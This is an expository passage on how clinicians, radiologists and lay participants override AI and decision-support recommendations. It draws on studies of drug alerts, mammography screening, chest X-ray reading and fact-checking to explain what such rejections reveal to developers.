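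### What counts as an appropriate override

Reviewers in these studies write criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines and their own clinical experience, and then check each override against the chart. They tend to agree, and the review reports kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. But high agreement only shows that two reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way. Across studies, the share of drug-interaction alert overrides judged appropriate runs from 0% to 95%, and some of that spread must come from differences in criteria, alerts and patients.

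The 0% comes from only 15 overrides, in a study limited to cases where the doctor chose "inaccurate warning" as the reason. In the same study, 40 of 48 allergy overrides were appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Few doctors chose this reason, but a specific complaint seems more useful to a developer than a vague one, even if people make it much less often.

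Vague reasons for overriding an alert are much more common. The reasons doctors gave most often were "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated before". A doctor who overrides an interaction warning and then orders the blood test it called for has taken the risk seriously, so this looks more like modifying the recommendation than rejecting it.

Samal and colleagues examined a similar case, a blood-pressure alert that doctors overrode 742 times. In 650 of those overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Doctors said they would order a different dose in only 11 responses. A learner that counted all 742 overrides as decisions against treating the patient would have misread nearly nine in ten.

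Another limitation of chart reviews is that most examine only overrides, so they miss cases where a doctor accepts a bad warning and withholds a drug the patient needed. A review of overrides alone can estimate how many rejections were justified, but it can't estimate $s$, the chance that a doctor rejects a wrong recommendation, or $f$, the chance that a doctor rejects a right one. To estimate those, reviewers have to include accepted alerts and judge each alert separately from the doctor's response.

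*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* does both for 20 frequently overridden alerts. It also found that many physicians who accepted a warning later prescribed the same drug anyway, and it counts an acceptance as an override if the identical prescription reappears within 48 hours. Samal and colleagues suspected the reverse, that doctors dismissed an alert and then placed the order elsewhere. A developer should therefore check the orders over the next day or two, whether the doctor accepted or dismissed the alert.

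### Harm after overrides

Only five of the 23 studies in the review looked for harm to patients. All five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

In the study of the six Boston units, two pharmacists classified 2,448 overrides as appropriate or not. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' classifications, then checked the patients who had received the drug for injuries it might have caused. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

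This supports the pharmacists' judgement, because their criteria predicted an outcome they had not measured. The size of the effect is less certain. Of the 56 injuries, the reviewers considered only four definite, and the rest could have had other causes. The most common injury was an electrical change on a heart tracing, which raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but usually causes no symptoms. Sicker patients may also have had more questionable prescriptions and more complications, although the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness.

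Some patients also came to harm after a justified override. A doctor can weigh a risk correctly, accept it and be unlucky. A system that learned only from outcomes would count that override as a mistake, and a reckless one as a success whenever the patient happened to be fine. Luck averages out over enough cases, but a hospital may have only a few dozen overrides of a given alert with a clear outcome.

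### Complaints that exposed broken alerts

Doctors sometimes type a reason when they override an alert, and a hospital can learn a lot from reading these comments. At Partners HealthCare, a group of hospitals in Boston, the software stored the comments for audits but did not pass them to the people who maintained the alerts. A student researcher reviewing the overrides noticed how angry some of the comments were. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then investigated every alert rule with at least ten comments (*Cranky comments*, 2018).

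For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired at least once when its stated conditions were not met. It counted as improvable if it worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. Of 120 rules, 62 were broken and 13 were improvable. The comments revealed no fault in the other 45.

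One rule warned that a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium. Doctors replied that the potassium was normal, and they were right. The laboratory sometimes entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged sample, and the rule treated any word as a low value. Fixing the rule reduced the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software had filed it under a slightly different class. One comment on that alert was "you are stupid". A third rule called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, an immune suppressant, even when they were using it as eye drops.

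These faults resemble the miscalculated scores at the Allegheny County hotline. Doctors needed to know only their patient's drugs and test results to spot the faults.

Aaron and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find the faulty rules without anyone reading all 36,369 comments. They ranked the 120 rules three ways and counted how many of the top 20 were broken or improvable. With a random ranking, about 12 of the top 20 would be.

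| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| How often users commented on the alert | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| A classifier trained on hand-labelled comments | 17 | 0.738 |

The last column is the probability that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The tone of the complaints helped to identify faulty rules, but the number of complaints did not. Perhaps people comment on a sound alert because it interrupts them, but write "NOT ON CYCLOSPORINE" with a row of exclamation marks only when the alert is factually wrong.

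A rule counted as "broken" if it misfired even once, so some of the 62 rules may work well most of the time. But Aaron and colleagues could not detect faults in the 162 active rules with fewer than ten comments. The method also depends on staff writing meaningful comments, which those in the two Saudi hospitals described earlier rarely did.

Partners now emails its maintenance team every override comment each day, with the angry ones highlighted. *Why do users override alerts?* instead uses a language model to summarize such comments, which could help a hospital with too many to read.

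Comments can also point to bad timing. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts physicians to verify the list of medicines a patient was taking at home. It fires if a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. The physician is right to dismiss it, but the prompt is reasonable and would be useful an hour later.

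### Predicting which alerts doctors will dismiss

Even when nobody writes comments, a developer can look for patterns in who dismisses an alert and when. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, did this with two years of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The 139 alerts in the records fired 2,991,823 times, and users accepted 12.3% of those firings.

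The researchers first trained a model to predict whether a user would accept a given alert, from 2,689 facts available before it appeared, such as the patient's diagnoses, the department and the user's profession. They then extracted simple if-then rules from the model's predictions. A typical rule was that if the patient is in a hospice, the user is unlikely to accept a reminder about breast-cancer screening. Each rule became a suggestion, in this case to stop showing the reminder for hospice patients. The researchers kept a suggestion only if users had declined more than 98% of the alerts in the situation it described and it passed several other statistical tests. That left 1,727 suggestions.

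Liu and colleagues compared the suggestions with the hospital's log of changes to its alerts, and 76 fully or partly matched a change that staff had made. Through interviews with clinicians, they identified 20 more as correct. The 96 helpful suggestions would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total.

The examples below show why the other suggestions couldn't simply go into effect. In all five situations, users rarely accepted the alert.

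| Alert and situation | Clinicians' verdict | Likely reason for the rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against certain painkillers in pregnancy, on the ward for new mothers | Remove it there | The patient has given birth |
| Advice on a first dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, at anticoagulation clinics | Remove it there | Almost no patient at these clinics is new to the drug |
| Prompt to offer naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, at refill visits | Keep it | Opinions differed, and state law strongly encourages the offer |
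| Reminder to record a child's weight, at one hospital | Keep it | Staff may need training |
| Suicide-risk warning, for staff of one psychiatric department | Keep it | Staff may need training |

The suggestion about the suicide-risk alert was dangerous, even though the prediction behind it was accurate. Staff in that department nearly always dismissed the alert, but a clinician pointed out that a user's department has no bearing on whether a suicidal patient needs attention. A system that hid alerts whenever it predicted that staff would dismiss them would have hidden this one without anyone deciding to. If the staff dismissed it because they lacked training, hiding it would be suppression bias as Singh and colleagues define it.

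An earlier model from the same group could have automatically suppressed 54.1% of drug alerts while hiding only 0.9% of the alerts doctors accepted, an excellent result when measured against what doctors did. In the outpatient data above, however, doctors ignored 78% of kidney alerts and were usually wrong to, so a model trained to imitate them would learn to hide those alerts as well.

Two alerts account for 92% of the 9.3% reduction. One prompts staff to confirm that a patient in transit has reached their bed, and the other flags an incomplete list of home medicines. Without these two, the helpful suggestions would have removed less than 1% of all alerts. That would still be worth having, but most of the reduction came from paperwork alerts, where hiding a valid alert does fairly little harm.

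The 76 matches also support the method less than they appear to, because Vanderbilt's staff review alerts with low acceptance at monthly meetings and so were partly responding to the same signal as the model. The 20 suggestions that staff had not thought of are better evidence that the method adds something. The remaining 1,631 suggestions were not all bad, because some concerned alerts that the hospital had retired by 2023. Nobody has yet tested how the changes would affect patients.

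Low acceptance was a good guide to where to look for problems. Vanderbilt University Medical Center quotes Liu as saying that some dismissals arise from "downstream issues beyond the alerts themselves". After the model identified a situation where acceptance was low, a person had to work out whether the alert, the staff or the schedule was at fault.

### Mammograms that only the AI flagged

Breast-cancer screening shows disagreements more clearly than alerts do, because several readers judge the same image separately. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram. If any of them flagged one, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

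*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250. But the discussion panel was less likely to recall women whom only the AI had flagged (4.6%) than women whom only one radiologist had flagged (14.2%), Dembrower and colleagues reported in *Radiology* in March 2025. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

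The table converts these percentages into women, starting with 1,000 in each group.

| | Flagged only by the AI | Flagged only by one radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 46 | 142 |
| Cancers found in those recalled | 10 | 5 |
| Dismissed | 954 | 858 |
| Cancers among those dismissed | Unknown | Unknown |

The low recall rate and high yield of cancers fit two explanations. The panel may have been too skeptical of the AI, since the high yield suggests that it should have recalled more women from this group. The same figures could also come from a panel with perfect judgement. If the AI's solo flags consisted of a few obvious tumors that both radiologists had overlooked and several hundred harmless spots, such a panel would recall the obvious ones, find cancer in many of them and dismiss the rest.

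To distinguish between the two explanations, we need the cancer rate among the 954 women the panel did not recall. The 22% is an average over the women the panel was most worried about, so it is a poor guide to the risk for the next woman it would have recalled. This is the selective labels problem from the bail studies, except that the missing outcome often becomes known later. A woman with a missed cancer will usually be diagnosed after she notices symptoms or at her next screening.

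Some studies lose this advantage because of how they define the correct answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which mammograms with the AI's highest risk score go to a consensus meeting. Its main results count a case as negative if no cancer was found or if the meeting recommended no further tests. Under that definition, every AI flag that the meeting rejects counts as a false alarm, even if the patient has cancer.

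*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* applies two AI models to about 130,000 old mammograms from a Norwegian hospital and selects images that scored in the top 5% but that both radiologists had read as normal. It counts a case as cancer-free only if the woman had two further negative screenings. The study also includes earlier mammograms, where they exist, for radiologists to compare. That comparison could justify many rejections, because a suspicious patch that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one.

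### Following the women who went home

Norway has long-term data on what happens after a panel dismisses a flag, though both readers were human. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years after screening. Two radiologists had scored each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gave a score of 2 or more, the two discussed the case, and a third radiologist joined them if they couldn't agree.

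In 35,818 cases, one radiologist saw something suspicious and the other did not. The panel recalled 8,810 of these women and found cancer in 697 of them, or 7.9%. It dismissed the other 27,008, of whom 340, or 1.3%, were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years.

The panel was therefore far better than chance at deciding which lone flags to pursue. If all 340 cancers had been visible on the original image, the panel would have caught about two thirds of the cancers in this group. The true share is probably higher, because some tumors will have grown after the screening and some appeared away from the suspicious spot or in the other breast.

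Martiniussen and colleagues found that interval cancers, which come to light between two screenings, were more common among women whose flags the panel had dismissed (3.9 per 1,000) than among women whom neither radiologist had flagged (1.7 per 1,000). After adjusting for age and for whether it was the woman's first screening, they found that the dismissed group had 2.4 times the odds of interval cancer.

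Only part of the 2.4 figure can come from tumors that the panel saw and wrongly dismissed. Women whom the panel recalled, and whose further tests found nothing, also had raised odds of an interval cancer, at 1.8 times those of the unflagged group. Dismissal can't explain their higher risk, because they had received the extra tests. Some women seem to have breasts that both look suspicious and are more likely to develop cancer.

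These figures are a reason not to record a dismissal as proof of a normal mammogram when training a model on such decisions. About one in 80 of those labels would be wrong, and the errors would fall on the images where readers disagree, which the model most needs to get right. A developer could wait two years for the outcome, or give dismissed images a small probability of cancer instead of zero.

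The Norwegian rate also gives a rough illustration of how many cancers the ScreenTrustCAD figures may be missing. If 1.3% of the 954 women whom the panel dismissed after an AI flag were diagnosed with cancer within two years, that would be 12 women, slightly more than the 10 whose cancers the recalls found. The actual number could differ, because the Swedish AI's flags may be better or worse than a single Norwegian radiologist's, and a panel may reject them for different reasons.

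A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, did measure interval cancers with AI in use. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary double reading with a system in which an AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. ecancer reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the other (93 cases). So radiologists who were free to overrule the AI did at least about as well with it as without it. But the trial compared two whole ways of working, so we can't tell from the totals how many of the 82 women, if any, had a tumor that the AI marked and a radiologist dismissed.

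### A panel judges both sides of a disagreement

Outcomes are seldom useful for judging recommendations about everyday complaints such as a sore throat or a urinary infection, because most patients recover whatever the doctor does. In a 2025 study at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, experienced physicians judged the recommendations instead. The study, published in Annals of Internal Medicine, covered 461 visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic. Patients first answered an AI system's questions in a chat. The system then proposed a diagnosis and treatment, and a physician saw the patient by video and made the decision.

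The AI's proposal matched the physician's final decision in 57% of visits. For every pair that differed, and a sample of those that matched, the judges graded each recommendation as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. They rated 77% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians'. The AI received the better grade in 21% of visits and the physician in 11%, and they tied in the rest.

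Physicians more often missed warning signs or departed from guidelines, for example by prescribing an antibiotic without ordering a urine culture when the patient's history suggested a resistant infection. The AI, which had no access to the video call, was worse at adapting when the patient said something new during it. The physicians' better decisions tended to rest on private information, while many of their worse ones came from oversights that a reminder might have prevented. A developer with a recording of the call could try to tell whether a decision came from private information or an oversight.

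The results call for caution for two reasons. The judges knew which recommendation came from the AI, so their opinion of AI in general could have raised or lowered the grades. It is also unclear whether the physicians had read the AI's proposal before deciding. If a physician never saw it, the mismatch is a difference between two independent opinions, not a rejection. The study would then be a poor guide to how well doctors choose when to overrule an AI, but a rather good source of training data, because the AI would not have influenced the physician's opinion.

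The grades are also opinions about quality, and they favor what the judges can see in the record, such as care that follows guidelines. A physician who skipped a test because the patient couldn't afford it, but didn't record the reason, would lose marks.

### Warnings that are still open at the end of a visit

A system that checks a record more than once can show whether a clinician acted on a warning, even if the clinician never presses "accept". Penda Health, which runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses such a tool, AI Consult. It is built on a large language model and reviews the clinician's notes and plans during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda arrived at it. The company began with decision trees in its record software, which gave reminders for some common conditions but could not cover the variety of cases its clinicians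 saw. It then tried an early language-model assistant, and reviewers annotated cases to note how clinicians may have acted on its responses. As with the older tools, the clinician reviewed the output and made every decision.

If a serious warning appears after the clinician enters a diagnosis and disappears once they change the treatment, the change was probably a response to the warning. If the warning is still there when the visit ends, the clinician either rejected it or never dealt with it. Tracking whether the warning disappears is more informative than recording clicks on the alert, and it would not count an order placed outside the alert window as a rejection.

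The measure has a weakness, because the same model issues the warning and decides whether the clinician has resolved it. A clinician can clear a mistaken warning by giving an unnecessary treatment or by rewording the notes. A fall in open warnings could mean that clinicians are making fewer errors, or that they have learned how to clear the warnings. To find out which, Penda would need reviewers to read a sample of visits, including some in which the clinician complied, without seeing the warnings.

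## Experiments on why experts reject correct advice

A clinic's records show what a doctor did after seeing a recommendation, but not what she would have done without it, and often nobody knows which answer was right. In an experiment, researchers can choose cases whose answers they already know and decide who sees the machine's advice. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because the answer is known whatever the participant decides. Researchers can also give a piece of information to only some participants, which helps to distinguish experts who reject advice because they know more from those who misjudge how good the advice is.

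### Radiologists with and without the AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the history gave radiologists information the AI didn't have.

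The AI gave the probability that the patient had a given abnormality. The radiologist set a slider to her own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up, instead of clicking "accept" or "reject". This records how much the AI changed her assessment, which a log of accepted and rejected recommendations would not.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patient cases each, 15 in each condition. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Readings from the second and third groups show how one radiologist's estimate for one patient changes when the AI's prediction appears.

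The researchers defined the right answer as the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so "correct" here means agreeing with this panel. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

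The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. But the predictions did not bring their estimates significantly closer to the panel's verdict on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw them. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. The panel had read the same histories, which may favor participants who had them too, but the result supports the idea that radiologists have useful information that the model lacks.

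The AI's average effect combines gains and losses. Its predictions helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure without them, but hurt those who were already confident, and usually right, that there was no abnormality.

### Two mistakes in weighing a prediction

A reader who followed Bayes' rule and knew how reliable the AI was could not do worse on average by seeing its predictions, since she could always disregard them. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula in which a reader adds up two sources of evidence:

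$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b \cdot \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

Here $p$ is the reader's final probability, and her own odds are the odds she would have given without the AI. A Bayesian reader has $b = d = 1$ and calculates the AI's likelihood ratio conditional on what she has already seen. The radiologists' estimated weights were $b = 0.26$ for the AI and $d = 0.88$ for their own reading.

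Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 10%, and separate evidence from the AI multiplies the odds by nine. A Bayesian would arrive at 50%, but with the estimated weights the radiologist arrives at about 20%. The typical radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of one third. So she declines follow-up that she would have recommended if she had given the AI's evidence its full weight. From her decision alone, a developer could easily mistake this underweighting for a difference of clinical opinion.

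Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, meaning that a person gives the machine's evidence less weight than their own. Neglect alone can only reduce the benefit of good advice, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the best estimate than she began. It therefore can't explain why uncertain predictions made the radiologists perform worse.

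Their other mistake was a form of correlation neglect. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Suppose an abnormality affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who finds an X-ray suspicious puts the chance at 40%, while the AI predicts 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, she treats it as evidence of the abnormality, and with the estimated weights her probability rises to about 50%. But if the AI usually predicts 60% when an X-ray looks this suspicious to her, 30% is evidence against the abnormality, and she should have lowered her estimate.

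The radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas the Bayesian calculation called for lowering them. The researchers compared three versions of the formula. The version in which radiologists treat the two signals as independent fits the data far better than the two that allow for the overlap.

The researchers also sorted readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the prediction as fully independent evidence. Error here is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the radiologist's probability and the panel's yes-or-no verdict. The average error is 0.22.

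| Effect of treating the AI's prediction as independent | Share of readings | Change in error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves it the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The three changes almost cancel when weighted by each group's share, which is why the AI appeared to have no effect on average. The researchers estimate that a Bayesian reader would improve in all three groups, for a combined improvement of about 0.077, or roughly a third of the average error.

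Fear of liability doesn't fit the data. It could produce a similar pattern if radiologists were willing to raise an estimate after seeing the AI but reluctant to rule anything out. But the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and the AI helped them most in these cases.

These mistakes have different effects on a system that learns from rejections. A radiologist who gives the AI little weight ends up close to the opinion she would have formed alone. Her rejection may be a poor decision, but it is fairly good data because it depends less on the model the developer wants to check. If she treats evidence she shares with the AI as independent, she contaminates the data, because her final answer partly reflects the model's reading, sometimes shifted in the wrong direction.

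The researchers calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behave. Under the best arrangement, the AI alone or a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction decides most cases, and a radiologist who has seen it decides few. Radiologists take part in about half of all cases, even when a missed abnormality is very harmful. A hospital that adopted this arrangement would collect radiologists' unaided opinions only on cases where the AI was unsure, so the AI's developers would learn little about its confident mistakes.

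### Fact-checkers who overrated their own evidence

Members of the public make a different mistake with a similar result. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people recruited online to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. Beside each statement, they saw the probability that it was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, a leading language model when the experiment ran in 2024. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

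Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, about the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure, classifying 62% of statements correctly when it gave a 50% chance of truth. But they did worse when it put the chance below 33% or above 69%. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) quotes Moehring as saying that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. About one in 20 such statements is false, so some of those overrides were right, but overall participants would have done better to follow every confident prediction.

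People could override a confident AI because they undervalue its evidence or overvalue their own. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the two effects separately, partly by giving a second group of participants some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. They found that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, which is direct evidence of overconfidence.

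The table applies the weights from both experiments to one invented case. A statement is initially equally likely to be true or false. The AI gives a 95% probability that it is true, or odds of 19 to 1, and the person's own separate evidence favors false by 5 to 1.

| Reader | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Final probability that it's true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 79% |
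| Typical radiologist | 0.26 | 0.88 | 34% |
| Typical fact-checker | 0.8 | 1.6 | 45% |

The typical radiologist and the typical fact-checker both reject advice that is probably right, and a log would record the same response from each. The radiologist gives her own evidence about the right weight but gives the AI's too little. The fact-checker gives the AI most of the weight it deserves, then overrules it because he overrates what he found himself.

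Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments differed in task, AI and estimation method as well as participants.

Telling people how good the AI is, or how good they are, may not be enough to solve the problem, because both groups had already received some of that information. The radiologists had studied the AI's performance figures and fifty examples of its output, and only 16% of them thought it inaccurate, but they still gave it little weight. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and remained overconfident.

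Such rejections reduce accuracy more as models improve. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the researchers predicted that people who saw GPT-4o's probabilities and made every decision would be right 74.1% of the time, slightly better than that model alone. They repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the web. It was right 86.4% of the time alone, but the prediction fell to 83.0% with people making the final decisions. Nobody tested this second prediction in an experiment, and it assumes that people respond to a stated probability in the same way whichever model it comes from.

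The experiment's answer key also had flaws. When the researchers examined 20 statements that GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get wrong, they attributed 12 of the errors to an incorrect or ambiguous answer in the database. Researchers who study rejections of a very accurate model have to check the answer key with particular care, because mistakes in the key can account for a large share of the model's apparent errors.

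### Hiding the predictions that do harm

The radiologists did worse after seeing the AI's uncertain predictions, so a designer might have the AI withhold them. Radiologists could misinterpret the middling probabilities, and without them would have relied on their own view of the X-ray.

The fact-checking results give less reason to hide the AI's prediction from people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested a policy in which the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the AI's probability for the uncertain statements and 74.7% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. People who decided every statement were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's help and 68.9% without it. Most of the gain from the best policy therefore came from letting the AI decide the confident cases, where people would sometimes have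 overruled it.

That recommendation is hard to apply in medicine, where a hospital may be unwilling to let software decide alone. If a person must make every decision, showing the AI's probability clearly helps fact-checkers but had no average benefit for radiologists. A hospital would need to test its own staff before choosing what to display.

### Accepting without looking

Automation bias pushes people towards accepting advice, and researchers can look for it by timing their decisions. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Seeing an AI prediction reduced the time they spent, their web searches and their reported use of outside sources by 9% to 11%, compared with seeing none.

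This did little damage to their answers, but other experiments have found greater damage. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, relays an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless, missed some brilliant applicants and made worse decisions than recruiters with a lower-quality AI or none. According to Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, more precise AI advice reduced effort in Dell'Acqua's study by nearly 40%.

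The same person can be both careless and stubborn. The fact-checkers put the least work into the statements where the AI was confident, and they lost accuracy on those statements by not following it. Some seem to have glanced at a statement, formed an opinion and trusted it over the AI's. If experts do this too, a quick rejection of confident advice is weak evidence against the model, and it would be worth logging how long experts take to respond to a recommendation. Quick acceptances, like Clinician C's, are also weak evidence.

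### Explanations, accusations and marks

Some features of AI recommendations change how often people reject them without making people better at rejecting the incorrect ones. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl in which an AI read 134,436 short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Human participants then read biographies and decided whether to override the AI. The AI highlighted words to explain its prediction. Sometimes these were relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and sometimes they indicated gender, such as "he" or "she".

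Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The suspicion was reasonable, since a model that relies on "she" to identify a teacher is using a stereotype. But the model may still be right about that person, and the reader can't tell from the highlighted word.

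A 4.5-point increase in rejections can affect a log more than it might seem. The careful expert from the earlier calculations rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If an explanation makes her 4.5 points more likely to reject either kind, the likelihood ratio of her rejection falls from 6 to about 4.4. Her rejections would still usefully show a developer that users distrust the model's reasons, but they would be weaker evidence that its answers are wrong.

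Other experiments with explanations give mixed results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but it isn't clear whether the explanations helped people judge the AI or just persuaded them to follow it. In many studies, explanations made people worse at telling when to rely on the AI. They can also increase confidence without improving decisions. So if users reject fewer recommendations after a developer adds explanations, that doesn't prove they understand the model better.

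Whether people accept advice also depends on what it says about another person. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and surgery were truthful. Each person read ten accounts, each with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector. The researchers made the detector right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others, and they varied how confident it appeared.

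People followed the accurate detector more than the inaccurate one. But the more confident the detector was, the further they departed from its verdict, especially when it called an account a lie. Their involvement either reduced the detector's accuracy or made no difference. Accuracy fell more sharply in an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, from 69% for the program alone to chance level once people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

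The scale may explain part of the effect of confidence. The detector's verdicts ran from 0 to 50 in either direction, so someone who answers near the middle is further from a very confident verdict than from a hesitant one. The scale alone wouldn't explain why accusations fared worst. Loconte and colleagues point to people's inflated view of their own ability to spot lies, their habit of assuming honesty, and the social consequences of calling someone a liar. The last is a difference in objectives, since a person may think an account is probably false and still not want to accuse its writer. A developer who treated that reluctance as a factual correction would make the detector too likely to judge accounts true.

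Teachers showed the opposite tendency in an experiment published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. The more than 1,300 participants corrected an unfairly harsh mark less often when it was labeled as given by an AI. If teachers behave this way at work, a model that marks too harshly will receive fewer corrections than a harsh colleague would, and its developer may conclude that the marks are fair.

### Rejecting advice to look useful

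An expert may also reject advice to improve her reputation, which is the career concern in *Attribution and Persuasion*. If a radiologist agrees with the AI on every X-ray, her employer may wonder why it pays for both. Her contribution is visible only when she disagrees with the AI. When nobody checks the outcome, rejecting advice needlessly makes her look independent and does her little harm.

The radiology experiment suggests that concern for reputation isn't needed to explain why experts neglect an AI's advice. The radiologists were reading past cases, knew they were taking part in research, and gave answers that had no obvious bearing on their careers. They still gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Paying some of them a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knew the better answer and withheld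 it.

In a hospital, reputation could add to this neglect or offset it. A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong faces the penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, which pushes her to accept its advice. Researchers could measure the effect of reputation by randomly varying whether colleagues see the AI's advice beside the doctor's decision. If the same doctors reject more advice when colleagues can see it, and are no more accurate, the extra rejections are probably meant to impress those colleagues.

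### What clinicians say they are doing

The reasons experts give usually concern the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues observed intensive-care clinicians responding to the AI's sepsis advice in four ways: ignoring it, relying on it, considering it, and negotiating with it, which is the partial acceptance described earlier. Many attributed their doubts to bedside information the AI lacked.

This explanation is plausible, and the radiology experiment confirms that private information improves decisions. The experiment also tests whether private information is what drives experts away from the AI. If it were, radiologists who saw the clinical history should have ended up further from the AI's predictions than those who saw only the X-ray, but Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference. The test isn't conclusive, because a patient's history can move a radiologist towards the AI in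 one case and away from it in another. Still, the result suggests that much of the distance between the experts' assessments and the AI's predictions would remain if the AI had the same history.

The clinicians could be sincere and still be mistaken about this. A person who gives an AI a quarter of the weight it deserves doesn't feel that she is neglecting it. When its number conflicts with her own view, she looks for a reason and can nearly always find some fact about the patient that the software didn't use. It would help developers to know whether the stated fact changed the decision, and they can test this by showing other experts the same case without that fact.

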